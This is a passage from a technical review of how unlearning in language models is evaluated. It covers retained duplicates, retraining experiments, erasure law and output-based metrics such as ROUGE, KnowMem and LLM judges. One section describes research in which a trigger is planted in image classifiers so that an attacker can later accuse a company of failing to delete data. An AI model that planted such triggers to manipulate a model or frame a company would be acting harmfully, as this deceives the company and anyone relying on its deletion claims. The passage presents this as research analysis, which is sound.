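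Liu and colleagues then took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25, and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. The smallest model completed 76,648 of these sequences and the largest 175,813. They removed the completed sequences from the training data, trained a new model of the same size from scratch, and ran the test again. They did this with four filters. The weakest deleted only exact copies of a completed sequence, and the others deleted any passage that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a completed sequence.

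| Passages deleted | 350M | 774M | 1.6B | 2.8B | Share of all training tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 47.9% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 40.7% | 0.05% |
| Any that share 20 tokens in a row | 9.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 0.6% |
| Any that share 10 tokens in a row | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| Any that share 5 tokens in a row | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 31% |

The columns for the four models give the percentage of removed sequences that each retrained model still completed word for word. Liu and colleagues summarize the first row as "as high as 40%", although the smallest model reached 48 per cent. By the usual definition, these models have perfectly unlearned the exact sequences, but a completion test would still have found a large part of the forget set in their outputs. Liu and colleagues therefore caution against relying on unlearning to keep a text out of a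 model's output.

Some sequences survived because the filters missed near-duplicates of them. One sequence that survived the exact filter quotes the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, on the right to a speedy trial. The remaining data contained the same passage with a comma missing and "state" in lower case, so the filter did not remove it. The search for near-duplicates took so much computation that it covered only six sequences, two for each of the three weaker filters. It found near-duplicates for all six, but that sample is too small to show how many of the tens of thousands of survivors had them.

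Many of the removed texts that a retrained model could still complete came from templates. For example, a model retrained after the exact filter could still complete a page with questions about the Irish McSweeney family's origin and coat of arms. The same website has such pages for many surnames. A model can learn the template from those pages and copy "McSweeney" from the prompt, even if no other page mentions that family.

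With stronger filters, the texts the model could still produce were more predictable. The five-token filter deleted every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with any of the removed sequences, but the model could still produce some of those sequences, including the ten times table, alphabetical indexes and the same heading repeated several times. It also continued a list of US presidents and their years in office, going from John Adams to James Madison. It presumably put the list together from what other texts say about the individual presidents.

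Liu and colleagues chose their sequences because the original model could complete them, and such sequences are more likely than most text to occur many times on the web. The 40 per cent therefore does not estimate how often a retrained model will produce an ordinary forgotten text, such as a news report that the original model could not recite. The test also counts only word-for-word completion.

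Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can reproduce a text that none of its training examples contains in full. They took three recent passages of about 250 tokens each, including part of a New York Times article, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. One method replaced about half the tokens with random ones, at different positions each time, so the errors varied between versions while the correct tokens stayed the same. After fine-tuning on such versions of one passage, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced the original word for word. Splitting the text into short overlapping pieces worked much less well, and most of the models failed with pieces of 25 tokens.

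This experiment used far more versions of each passage than a deletion request would usually leave behind, and the researchers made them from the passage itself. It shows what a model can reproduce from a set of imperfect copies, but a single paraphrase contains much less information about the exact wording.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the test with exact removal on a newer model, OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They chose 1,000 passages for which a saved version of the model, given 25 tokens, could produce the next 25. Software licences and other standard wording were common among the passages the model could complete. Bordt and Pawelczyk took out every training sequence that contained a chosen passage, put other text in its place, and trained a new model on 210 billion tokens. The new model had the same starting weights as the original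 and the same data in the same order, apart from these replacements and nine other small experiments in the same run.

The new model completed 74.4 per cent of the passages. Its training data were about six times as large as Liu and colleagues', so they may have contained more near-duplicates of each passage. Standard wording also has many near-duplicates in any case. The new model may have failed to complete some of the other 25.6 per cent for reasons unrelated to the deletion. The original model, which had trained on the passages, also completed fewer of them at other points in its training than at the point Bordt and Pawelczyk used to choose them.

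### A planted trigger in image classifiers

Experiments on images offer a cleaner test because researchers can plant a pattern that ordinary data would never contain. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who adds duplicates of other people's data to a training set and later asks the company to delete them. The company complies, but the originals remain. The attacker then tests the model, finds that the deleted data still appears to affect it, and accuses the company of dishonesty.

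In the main experiment, the researchers put a trigger on 600 CIFAR-10 images to be forgotten and on their duplicates in the retain set. A trigger is a mark that makes a classifier assign any image carrying it to a chosen class. Before unlearning, the trigger worked on 99.98 per cent of the forgotten images. After retraining without those images, it still worked on 99.96 per cent of them (the figure in the paper's table; the text gives 99.6). The retrained model never saw the forgotten images, but it learned the same trigger from their duplicates.

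The duplicates here are more uniform than two news reports. All 600 retained images associate one mark with one class, so the model is trained on 600 examples of a very simple rule. The near-perfect survival of the trigger therefore doesn't show how much of a text a paraphrase would preserve. Classifiers also choose among a few classes rather than generating text.

Ye and colleagues also tested relabelling, an unlearning method that trains the model further on the forgotten images with random wrong labels. This reduced the trigger's success on those images to 1.14 per cent, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary test images from 68.62 to 11.77 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. A model that can no longer classify anything will also stop putting marked images in the chosen class, so the trigger's low success rate is poor evidence that the model has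 forgotten them.

Even then, the trigger worked on 79.3 per cent of the retained duplicates. This is puzzling because the paper describes them as complete duplicates, and a classifier should treat identical images identically. The two sets must have differed in some way when the researchers tested the model.

### Separating duplicates from generalisation

A retrained model can produce a forgotten text's content because a retained duplicate contains it, or because the model generalises from patterns or facts it learned elsewhere. For example, a model that has learned to multiply can produce the times table without a copy of it. Lu and colleagues also give both causes when they explain why a good score on forgotten texts is not evidence that unlearning failed.

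The retrained model alone cannot distinguish the two causes, so an experiment needs another model, trained on the retain set without the duplicates. For the football match, the comparison looks like this:

| Model | A's report in training data | B's report in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes |
| Retrained | No | Yes |
| Retrained without duplicates | No | No |

The evaluator asks all three models the same questions about A's report. Suppose the original model answers 80 per cent correctly, the retrained model 65 per cent and the third model 20 per cent, and that guessing would give 5 per cent. B's report then accounts for 45 points of the retrained model's score, and generalisation accounts for the 15 points between the third model's score and guessing. A's report adds another 15 points in the original model, and perfect unlearning would remove only these.

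Deleting the duplicates also makes the training set smaller, so for a fair comparison the researchers should replace them with unrelated text, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did with their passages. They should also train each model several times to average out the randomness of training. If they only fine-tune an existing model, they should test it first, because it may already have learned the content. Lu and colleagues reduced this risk by using abstracts published after the release of Llama 2, the model they fine-tuned.

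The four filters of Liu and colleagues approximate this design, because each deletes more of a sequence's neighbours than the one before. The 1.6-billion-parameter model's completion rate fell from 40.1 per cent with the exact filter to 2.6 per cent with the ten-token filter. Most of the sequences it could still complete after exact removal therefore seem to have depended on passages that shared at least ten consecutive tokens with a removed sequence. The ten-token filter deleted only 1.6 per cent of the training data, so a general loss of ability probably does not explain the fall. That explanation is harder to rule out for the five-token filter, which deleted 31 per cent.

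Liu and colleagues also looked for generalisation among the sequences the retrained model could still complete. They tested whether the published GPT-2 could complete the same sequences, whether a model trained on a separate part of FineWeb-Edu could do so, and whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified them as continuations of a pattern. All three measures rose as the filters became stronger. The first two cannot fully separate generalisation from duplication, because the other models' training data may also contain duplicates. The Sixth Amendment, for example, is probably in the training data of any model trained on web pages. Liu and colleagues accept that none of the three measures separates the two causes perfectly.

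A comparison with unseen data takes less compute than one with another model. Ye and colleagues found that a classifier retrained without 600 CIFAR-10 images, but with their duplicates, classified 72.2 per cent of the forgotten images correctly and 67.8 per cent of ordinary test images. They attributed the higher figure mainly to the duplicates, since generalisation should help equally with both sets. This argument is reasonable if the two sets are equally difficult, but the gap disappeared when they increased the number of forgotten images to 2,000, with accuracy of 67.8 per cent on the forgotten images and 68.0 per cent on the test images. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, the difference was close to 4 points with both 600 and 2,000 forgotten images. The duplicates may well have helped, but an effect this small is difficult to distinguish from chance differences between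 sets of images.

Invented content makes it easier to separate the effect of retained duplicates from guessing. Nobody could guess the planted trigger from ordinary photographs, so if it survives retraining, the retained duplicates must be responsible. The same applies to an invented author's birthplace if exactly one retained text gives it. The separation is harder with real news, because a model trained on text saying that Silva takes all of Rovers' penalties could infer the scorer from a report that mentions only a late penalty.

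For real texts, the result also depends on how well the researchers searched for duplicates. If they miss a paraphrase, it stays in the training data of the model that is supposed to have seen no duplicates. That model then answers more questions correctly, and the researchers wrongly attribute the extra correct answers to generalisation. The measured contribution of duplicates is therefore likely to be too low, especially when the training set has billions of tokens.

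## Whether deletion means removing a text's influence or removing what it says

Suppose the company retrains without A's report, and the new model still answers "Silva" when a user asks who scored the winning goal. Whether the company has done what agency A asked depends on whether A wanted to remove the report's influence or what the report says. Researchers use "unlearning" for both goals, and a retained duplicate can make them conflict.

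Influence removal means producing the model that would exist if the company had never trained on the text. This definition by retraining sets no limit on what the model may output. Knowledge removal means that the model no longer has the content, wherever it learned it. Output suppression, a narrower version, requires only that the model not generate a particular text. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction between "data-level" and "knowledge-level" unlearning, and they connect the data-level goal with privacy and the knowledge-level goal with copyright and safety.

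A song shows the conflict more clearly than a match report does, because people copy lyrics word for word. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched a collection of text from the later training of the Olmo 3 models for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Matching runs of at least five words covered 94.2 per cent of the song and came from at least 147 documents. Across the sources they examined, the lyrics appeared in a Python file, a newspaper article about a flash mob and a food review that worked the chorus into a description of a sandwich. Suppose the song's publisher asks the company to delete the text of the publisher's own lyrics page, and the other copies of the lyrics stay.

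| Behaviour after the deletion | Verdict under influence removal | Verdict under knowledge removal or output suppression |
|---|---|---|
| The model names Silva, whom B's report also names | As expected | Failure |
| The model cannot name the scorer | Probable damage to what it learned from B's report | Success |
| The model continues the chorus, which many retained pages contain | As expected | Failure |
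| The model cannot continue the chorus | Probable damage to what it learned from those pages | Success |

The verdicts differ only because other copies of the content exist. If there were none, as with TOFU's invented authors, a model that produced the content would probably fail under either definition of deletion.

### The argument from retraining

The case against treating output as proof of failure has two premises and a conclusion:

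1. A model retrained without a text has perfectly unlearned it.
2. If the retain set holds a duplicate of the text, the retrained model can still produce the content.
3. A model that produces the content may therefore have perfectly unlearned the text, so the output alone does not show that unlearning failed.

Anyone whose goal is knowledge removal will reject premise 1, because for them a retrained model that names Silva has not unlearned enough. For influence removal the premise is true by definition, but "influence" then means only the effect of the company's own use of A's text. If B's reporter missed the match and rewrote A's report, B's report would not exist without A's, so A's work still affects the retrained model through B's. This narrow meaning seems right for a request to a company, which controls what it trains on but not what B publishes, though A may disagree.

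The premise can also fail in practice if researchers repeat only the fine-tuning, because the general model may already have met the forgotten text.

Liu and colleagues suggest that tests of whether a text was in the training data could treat a group of similar texts as one unit. If the company applied this idea to deletion, it would remove B's report from the training set along with A's, and removing the influence of A's report would nearly coincide with removing what it says. But B made no request, and the company would be removing its report because of A's request.

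The experiments in the previous section support premise 2, although they do not show that a duplicate always has this effect. The argument requires only that it can, because one perfectly unlearned model that produces the content is enough to refute the rule that producing it means failure.

Output can still be evidence of whether a model has unlearned a text, but a duplicate in the retain set makes a correct answer much weaker evidence that it has not. In the earlier example, the original model answered 80 per cent of the questions about A's report correctly, the model retrained without A's report but with B's answered 65 per cent, and a model retrained without either report answered 20 per cent. If an evaluator initially thinks a model is equally likely to be the original or a perfectly unlearned one, and B's report is in the retain set, one correct answer raises the probability that the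 model is the original from 50 per cent to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.65), or 55 per cent. If no duplicate exists, the probability rises to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20), or 80 per cent.

The argument also applies only to what the duplicate contains. If A misspelled a player's name in an unusual way and the model reproduces the misspelling, B's report can't be the source.

### What the person asking wants

But people who ask for deletion often care about what the model outputs, not what it was trained on. Someone whose home address is on ten websites gains little if the company deletes one page and the model still outputs the address. The song's publisher loses just as much when the model reproduces the chorus, no matter which page the lyrics came from. Liu and colleagues call output suppression a common goal of unlearning, but warn that unlearning alone may not achieve it.

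The objection is a good one, but it describes a different request. To meet that request, the company must either find and remove every copy that supports the output or filter what the model produces before users see it. A filter leaves the weights unchanged, so it removes none of the text's influence. The company must also keep the text, or a fingerprint of it, to recognise it, and a filter that looks for exact wording will miss paraphrases. Removing every copy affects people who never asked for a deletion. In the match example, the model would have to forget the result of a game that B also reported.

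Lu and colleagues criticize output-based metrics only for cases where data owners want the influence of their data removed. In those cases, they write, the model should keep the content if other copies remain. They accept that when the goal is to remove knowledge, a metric that directly tests whether the model can answer, such as KnowMem, is the better measure. Their argument against KnowMem therefore does not apply to a developer who wants a model without hazardous knowledge.

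Erasure law fits neither goal exactly. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, on certain grounds, to have an organisation erase "personal data concerning him or her". Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so the right covers information about someone regardless of who wrote it. If both match reports described Silva's medical history, a valid request from Silva would cover both, although the exception for freedom of expression and information might protect a news report. Agency A could not use Article 17 to withdraw its report, because only natural persons have the right. It would have to rely on something like copyright, which protects the report's wording but not the news in it.

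Article 17 requires an organisation that has made a person's data public to take reasonable steps to tell others who process the data that the person wants links and copies erased. It does not make the organisation responsible for deleting copies that others hold.

The California Consumer Privacy Act is narrower than the European text. Section 1798.105 lets consumers ask a business to delete personal information that the business collected from them, so its wording does not cover a copy from another source. For facts about a person, the Californian text is closer to removing one source's contribution, while the European text is closer to removing knowledge. Neither wording makes clear what an organisation must do to a trained model's weights.

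### Facts that a model can still infer

Even a model that no longer states a fact may hold others that give it away. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, offer the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. They count a fact as forgotten only if a capable adversary could not infer it from what the model still holds. In symbols, an algorithm achieves γ-knowledge unlearning of a fact e if

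f(G, e) ≤ γ,

where G is the set of facts the unlearned model holds, each with a level of confidence, f scores how strongly those facts support e, and γ is the highest score the evaluator will accept.

Nobody can list everything a model knows, so Wei and colleagues approximate G by asking about facts near the target:

1. They choose 200 facts that the model knows from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia, and apply an unlearning algorithm to them.
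2. They ask the unlearned model about related facts, in chains of up to three steps, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the possible answers.
3. They keep a fact if the model answers "Yes" and the entropy of its three answer probabilities is at most 1 bit. Entropy measures uncertainty, and an even split between two answers gives exactly 1 bit.
4. OpenAI's o4-mini rates from 0 to 5 how surely the target follows from the facts they kept.

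Their effectiveness score is the average relative fall in this rating after unlearning. They tested five algorithms on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In most settings the score was at least 20 per cent lower than when they asked only about the target fact, and in more than half it was over 30 per cent lower. To check the judge, they had three PhD students rate 50 cases, and the students' ratings correlated strongly with the judge's.

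One unlearning target was the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the entropy of the model's answer from 0.252 to 1.127 bits, above the 1-bit limit, so the target counted as forgotten. But the model retained the claims that B+H is known for a company called Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from these two claims. This was a reasonable guess rather than a deduction, since a property company can own buildings by many architects.

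This result is not a failure if deletion means removing a text's influence. If the company retrained without every text that credits B+H with the building, the new model could still learn the two supporting facts from other texts, and the judge could make the same guess. Wei and colleagues did not compare their unlearned models with retrained ones, so their scores do not show how much of the remaining knowledge would also remain after perfect influence removal.

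Their definition can also require a model to lose true facts that nobody asked to remove. The algorithms that came closest to meeting it caused losses well beyond what it requires. On Llama 3, the highest-scoring model, at 0.904, gave the same answers as before to only 17.5 per cent of questions about neighbouring facts, and those questions left out the supporting facts. In the match example, an evaluator using this definition would object to a retained sentence about United losing first place "with Saturday's defeat at Rovers", because it reveals who won.

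### Text derived from the forget set

Jia and colleagues test for knowledge that survives unlearning by using texts that build on the forgotten one. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on 12 fantasy novels and their fan fiction, then unlearned one novel, "Book X", which had appeared after the model's general training ended. They used negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to treat the forgotten text as a bad answer. They then scored the sentences of Book X's fan fiction with Min-K% Prob. The further a sentence's embedding lay from those of the novel, the less forgotten the sentence looked. Jia and colleagues consider this a flaw in the metric, because the fan fiction draws on the novel throughout.

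But the fan fiction was also in the fine-tuning data, and the researchers did not include it in the forget set. Min-K% Prob is a method for detecting training data, so it is correct to mark the fan fiction as training data. A model retrained without Book X would still have learned from the fan fiction. If deletion means removing a text's influence, the experiment shows that a text left in the training data still influences the model.

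Their main test avoids this problem by generating new sentences, which they call a surrogate set:

1. Fine-tune the original model again on the forget set, to find out which text becomes more probable.
2. Generate sentences and rephrase them repeatedly, favouring words that the extra training made more probable and pushing each sentence's embedding away from those of the forget set.
3. Keep a sentence only if it is fluent, if the extra training raised its probability by more than it did for at least a quarter of the forget set, and if its embedding is far enough from its 100 nearest neighbours there. The usual cut-off is 1.5 times the average distance within the forget set.
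4. Apply each metric to the unlearned model and compare the scores on the surrogate sentences with those on the forget set.

Jia and colleagues ran this on three models with three forget sets (Book X, toxic online comments and biology texts related to weapons), two unlearning algorithms and seven metrics, making 126 comparisons. They call a metric inconsistent if the two average scores differ by more than half a standard deviation. This happened in 77 comparisons (61.1 per cent), including 38 of the 42 for Book X, 22 of the 42 for the biology texts and 17 of the 42 for the comments. In 68 of the 77, the surrogate sentences looked less forgotten than the forget set, and in the other nine they looked more forgotten. Jia and colleagues conclude that current metrics often overstate success.

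For someone who wants knowledge removed, this is a fair warning against testing only on the forget set, at least for the novel. It is weaker evidence that the surviving knowledge came from the forget set. Training on a fantasy novel probably makes other fantasy prose more probable, even if it is unrelated to the plot. The surrogate sentences may also have scored higher than the novel before unlearning, since a model tends to assign high probability to text it generates. The comparison can't rule this out because it uses scores only from the unlearned models. A retrained model would have helped here too. If it gave the surrogate sentences similar scores, even a model with the forget set's influence perfectly removed would fail the same test. Jia and colleagues left out metrics that need a retrained model because retraining takes too much computation.

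They do not apply the test to requests to delete exact data, such as personally identifiable information, for which they say evaluators need no surrogate set. But earlier in the paper they list compliance with European data protection law among the reasons for erasing derived knowledge, so their line between privacy and knowledge removal is not entirely consistent. They also allow that a faithful test of knowledge removal may be impossible.

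### Finding the copies

An unlearning algorithm needs particular texts to work on, but the publisher who wants the chorus gone doesn't know which of the many copies enable the model to recite the song. The copies also multiply quickly. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024, and in a collection of web pages from January 2025, Jha and colleagues found 50-word runs matching the lyrics that together covered the whole song. Some of those runs occurred at least 10,000 times.

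Jha and colleagues found text matching about a fifth of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" in training data from before the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A company that removed every match would also remove the poem. A match also doesn't prove that the document containing it helped the model recite anything.

Jha and colleagues built CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 songs from the Billboard charts and 50 books, to test ways of choosing the forget set for such a request. A passage counts as extractable if the model, given 100 characters of a work, assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact 100 characters that follow. Each request names 50 works. Unlearning succeeds if it makes their passages unextractable without affecting other works or the model's general abilities.

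They chose forget sets by keyword search in two collections of training data and by exact matching in one of them. As a stress test, they also used a forget set made of the passages that the evaluation would check, which no real requester would have. They applied three unlearning algorithms: SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO; UNDIAL, which trains the model towards an adjusted version of its own predictions; and RMU, which disturbs the model's internal representation of the forgotten text. The table gives averages over three models. In each cell, the number before the slash is the percentage fall in extractable passages from the requested works, and the number after it is the percentage fall for works that nobody asked to remove.

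| How the researchers chose the forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, general training data | 10.5 / 18.7 | 98.2 / 83.5 | 32.8 / 35.5 |
| Keyword search, later training data | 6.8 / 20.1 | 92.9 / 86.5 | 37.4 / 48.2 |
| Exact matching, later training data | 7.9 / 20.6 | 84.5 / 79.0 | 34.8 / 44.3 |
| The test passages themselves | 100.0 / 84.9 | 100.0 / 84.1 | 67.5 / 66.1 |

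With SimNPO, forget sets built from search results hardly suppressed the requested works. The same forget sets worked well with UNDIAL, so poor search results alone do not explain the weak suppression. But in every case with strong suppression, the model also lost most of its ability to recite other works. The forget sets also differed in size, which changed the amount of training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the choice of text.

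The effect on general abilities depended on the algorithm. When Jha and colleagues used the test passages with SimNPO, the average over six general tests fell by 5.1 percentage points, and Llama 3.1's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell by 37.6. When they used UNDIAL with the same passages, the average rose by 0.1.

Jha and colleagues suggest that recall of other works fell because songs and books share text. But shared phrases can hardly explain a loss of more than 80 per cent. The algorithms may instead have made the models less likely to recite any lyrics or literature. Testing another kind of memorised text, such as legal boilerplate, would help distinguish the two explanations.

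CleanSlate also has 12,088 questions about the content of the works, which the model is supposed to keep answering correctly. One asks where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep (the cupboard under the stairs). In MUSE, which uses the Harry Potter books as a forget set, a correct answer to such a question would count as a sign that the model had not forgotten them. Both benchmarks evaluate a model's output, but CleanSlate requires removing only a book's wording, while MUSE also uses KnowMem to test whether the model has forgotten the facts in it.

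## Why output scores cannot tell forgotten texts from retained ones

Suppose agency A wants the company to remove only the influence of its report. To check the result, A needs a score that is high for texts the model learned from and low for texts it did not. The retrained model is a good test for such a score because it learned from every text in the retain set and none in the forget set. A score that fails to separate the two sets on the retrained model is unlikely to do better on an unlearned model, where nobody knows how much influence remains.

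### Separability

Lu and colleagues call this requirement separability. The evaluator draws one retained text r and one forgotten text f at random, queries the retrained model about each, and scores the replies. A separable score satisfies

Pr[score of r > score of f] ≈ 1.

The probability on the left is the AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC in membership inference. PrivLeak uses it to compare the forget set with held-out texts that no model was trained on, while separability uses it to compare the forget set with the retain set.

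Suppose two retained texts score 0.5 and 0.7, and two forgotten texts score 0.4 and 0.6. The retained text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. (A tie would count as half a pair.) No cut-off sorts these four texts without error. A cut-off of 0.45 accepts both retained texts but also the forgotten text that scores 0.6, while a cut-off of 0.65 rejects both forgotten texts but also the retained text that scores 0.5. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, even a high value cannot be used to predict the score after perfect unlearning, which is a matter of calibration.

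Some researchers use the AUROC to compare models instead of texts. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) defines a metric's "faithfulness" as its AUROC between 30 models trained with the forget set's knowledge and 30 trained without it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applies the same kind of test to 20 metrics. A metric can do well on one comparison and badly on the other. On MUSE's news articles, for example, KnowMem clearly distinguishes the original model from the retrained one, because both answer the same questions. But it may fail to distinguish forgotten texts from retained ones within a single model, where the questions also differ.

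### An experiment with added duplicates

Lu and colleagues measured separability with and without duplicates in a study first posted in May 2025. They fine-tuned Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7B using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the existing weights and trains a small number of new ones. One dataset was their collection of 8,000 arXiv abstracts from 20 "owners", with one owner's 400 abstracts as the forget set. The other was their version of TOFU, for which they used the model's chat variant and made 10 per cent of the data the forget set.

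For each dataset, they compared three retain sets: one with no added duplicates, one with their GPT-4 paraphrases of the forgotten texts, and one with exact copies. They fine-tuned models on each retain set with three random seeds. Because they fine-tuned only on the retain sets and used no unlearning algorithm, every model had perfectly unlearned the forget set by construction.

They scored each text by giving the model the first 50 tokens of an abstract or a TOFU question, generating ten replies and averaging the results. ROUGE here means ROUGE-L recall against the training text. For KnowMem, they used GPT-4 to write 8,000 questions and answers about the abstracts. They used the Truth Ratio only on TOFU, and presumably reversed it for this test, since it is lower for content the model has learned.

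| Dataset and score | AUROC, no duplicates | AUROC, semantic duplicates | AUROC, exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, ROUGE | 0.908 | 0.798 | 0.510 |
| TOFU, Truth Ratio | 0.747 | 0.472 | 0.508 |
| arXiv, ROUGE | 0.974 | 0.960 | 0.334 |
| arXiv, KnowMem | 0.491 | 0.450 | 0.492 |

The reported variation across seeds was at most 0.011, except for the Truth Ratio with semantic duplicates, where it was 0.054. That Truth Ratio result is therefore compatible with chance (0.5).

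### Why the scores fell

On TOFU, duplicates damaged both scores, but paraphrases damaged the Truth Ratio much more than ROUGE. The Truth Ratio uses the probability of a paraphrased correct answer, and training on a retained paraphrase also raises that probability. ROUGE measures overlap with the original wording, which a paraphrase only partly shares.

Output-based metrics cannot tell a forgotten text from an exact copy in the retain set. Both texts produce the same query, the model has only one distribution of replies to that query, and the metric compares the replies with the same reference. Any such metric therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 between the two.

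Lu and colleagues point out that exact copies made up only 5 per cent of the enlarged retain set of abstracts. However, those 400 copies covered every forgotten abstract. The model had in effect trained on the forgotten abstracts as often as on the others, so they scored like training texts when compared with the whole retain set.

The ROUGE AUROC of 0.334 on the abstracts needs another explanation. It means that the forgotten abstract outscored the retained one in about two pairs out of three. Lu and colleagues write that the AUROCs with exact duplicates fall to "around 0.5", which is true of TOFU but not of this figure. The three seeds agreed closely, and a run that trained all the weights instead of using LoRA gave 0.335, so the result is not an accident of one training run.

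Exact copies can explain a fall in AUROC to 0.5, but not below it. The rest probably comes from differences between subject categories, possibly in abstract length. ROUGE-L recall divides by the length of the reference, and the model stops after 200 tokens, so the model can reproduce all of a short abstract but only part of a long one. If the forgotten category has unusually short abstracts, they would score higher even if the model had learned all categories equally well. Repeating the experiment with each of the other categories as the forget set would test this. An evaluator could not solve the problem by reversing the score, because the retained abstracts score higher when there are no duplicates, with an AUROC of 0.974.

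With paraphrased abstracts, ROUGE's AUROC fell only from 0.974 to 0.960. Lu and colleagues attribute this small drop to heavy rewording, which for ROUGE is almost the same as having no duplicates. But by their figures, GPT-4 reworded the TOFU texts at least as heavily, and the AUROC there fell by 0.110.

The type of query probably matters too. A question about an author's birthplace has a short answer, and the question and the fact determine most of its words, so a model that learned the fact from a paraphrase will use many of the same words as the original. The continuation of an abstract can run to 200 tokens and leaves the model many more choices of wording.

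A further test supports the view that ROUGE depends on wording. To watermark the data, Lu and colleagues had a language model reword each owner's texts separately, so the "exact" copies no longer matched word for word. After fine-tuning on these versions, the AUROC of ROUGE with exact duplicates recovered to 0.926 on TOFU and 0.979 on the abstracts. The Truth Ratio and KnowMem, which are meant to measure knowledge, stayed at 0.509 and 0.444.

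KnowMem separated forgotten texts from retained ones no better than chance even without duplicates, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of duplicates. Its AUROC is also lower with paraphrases than with exact copies, which one would not expect if duplicates were lowering it. KnowMem may have been at chance because the model learned to continue abstracts but not to answer questions about them. Some answers may also share words with the reference only because both repeat the question.

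### How far the results carry

Llama-2-7B is a small and old model by 2026 standards. Lu and colleagues also tried Phi-1.5, a smaller model from Microsoft, and Llama-2-13B, but for these they report only their own watermark metric. Training all the weights of Llama-2-7B gave much the same AUROCs for ROUGE and KnowMem on the abstracts, though with a single seed. Newer models might learn more from each text, including each paraphrase, so it is hard to predict whether separability would improve or worsen.

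The researchers also injected the duplicates, one for every forgotten text. In an ordinary training set, some forgotten texts would have a duplicate and others would not, and the overall AUROC would be an average of the two cases. If one forgotten text in five had a paraphrase in the retain set, and the others behaved as they do without duplicates, the AUROC of the Truth Ratio would be

0.2 × 0.472 + 0.8 × 0.747 = 0.69.

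That is only a little below 0.747, even though the score would be useless for the texts with a paraphrase. An evaluator who reports a single AUROC for the whole forget set could easily miss this.

### Language models as judges

ROUGE counts matching words, and the Truth Ratio compares a handful of prepared answers, so neither checks whether the model's reply is correct. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing ROUGE with a language model as judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and labels the reply correct or incorrect.

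ROUGE can score a false statement above a true paraphrase, as in the cat and rat example. Singh and colleagues give similar examples in which the judge decides correctly. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes the same problem in unlearned models, whose scores can be close to zero even when their replies rephrase the sensitive information.

Singh and colleagues also had six people check the judge's decisions on 360 replies. All six agreed on 96.7 per cent of them, and pairs agreed on 97.8 per cent on average. These figures measure agreement among the six people rather than the judge's accuracy, but the paper also reports that the judge's decisions closely matched theirs. The six saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with a newer version changed the results by at most one percentage point.

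Judges are less reliable when they must make finer distinctions. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), the judge decided for each fact in an answer whether the model had disclosed it fully, partly or not at all. It matched a human on 81.8 per cent of 192 facts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 overall and 0.86 for full disclosure.

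Singh and colleagues also ask each question in many ways, because a model may fail on the original question but answer a rephrased version correctly. For their dataset of 100 questions about five historical events, including the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, they used 15 paraphrases of each question. They also asked each paraphrase again with three retained questions and answers placed before it, to encourage the model to answer. They count a fact as forgotten only if every reply is wrong.

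This worst-case test raised accuracy on the forget set by 31 per cent for the original model and by up to 43 per cent for unlearned ones, compared with asking each question once. On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, accuracy rose by 6 to 28 per cent for the unlearned models. The changes in ranking were modest. When the researchers moved from ROUGE to the worst-case judge score on RWKU, one method dropped a place on fill-in-the-blank questions, and the top two swapped places on ordinary questions. This comparison changes both the scoring and the queries, so it does not isolate the effect of the judge.

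Later work uses both ideas. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports the worst judge score over several paraphrases, and *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) has a judge rate how much a reply differs in meaning from the forgotten answer. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), a follow-up by the group behind the original proposal, found that models that seemed to forget well under an earlier evaluation did much worse on a broader set of questions, and some had not forgotten at all.

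All of this is evidence that judges detect knowledge better than ROUGE does, which is the right improvement for someone who wants the model to lose a fact altogether. But it doesn't show whether judges can tell which texts the model learned from.

### Why a better judge would not separate duplicates

Singh and colleagues did not measure separability, and Lu and colleagues did not test a judge, so the effect of a judge on separability can only be inferred. When the retrained model answers "Silva" because of B's report, a perfect judge rightly marks the answer correct, which is the same verdict it would give for a text the model had trained on.

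For a judge that answers yes or no, the AUROC has a short formula. If the judge accepts a share p of the answers about retained texts and a share q of the answers about forgotten ones, then, with ties counting as half,

AUROC = 1/2 + (p − q)/2.

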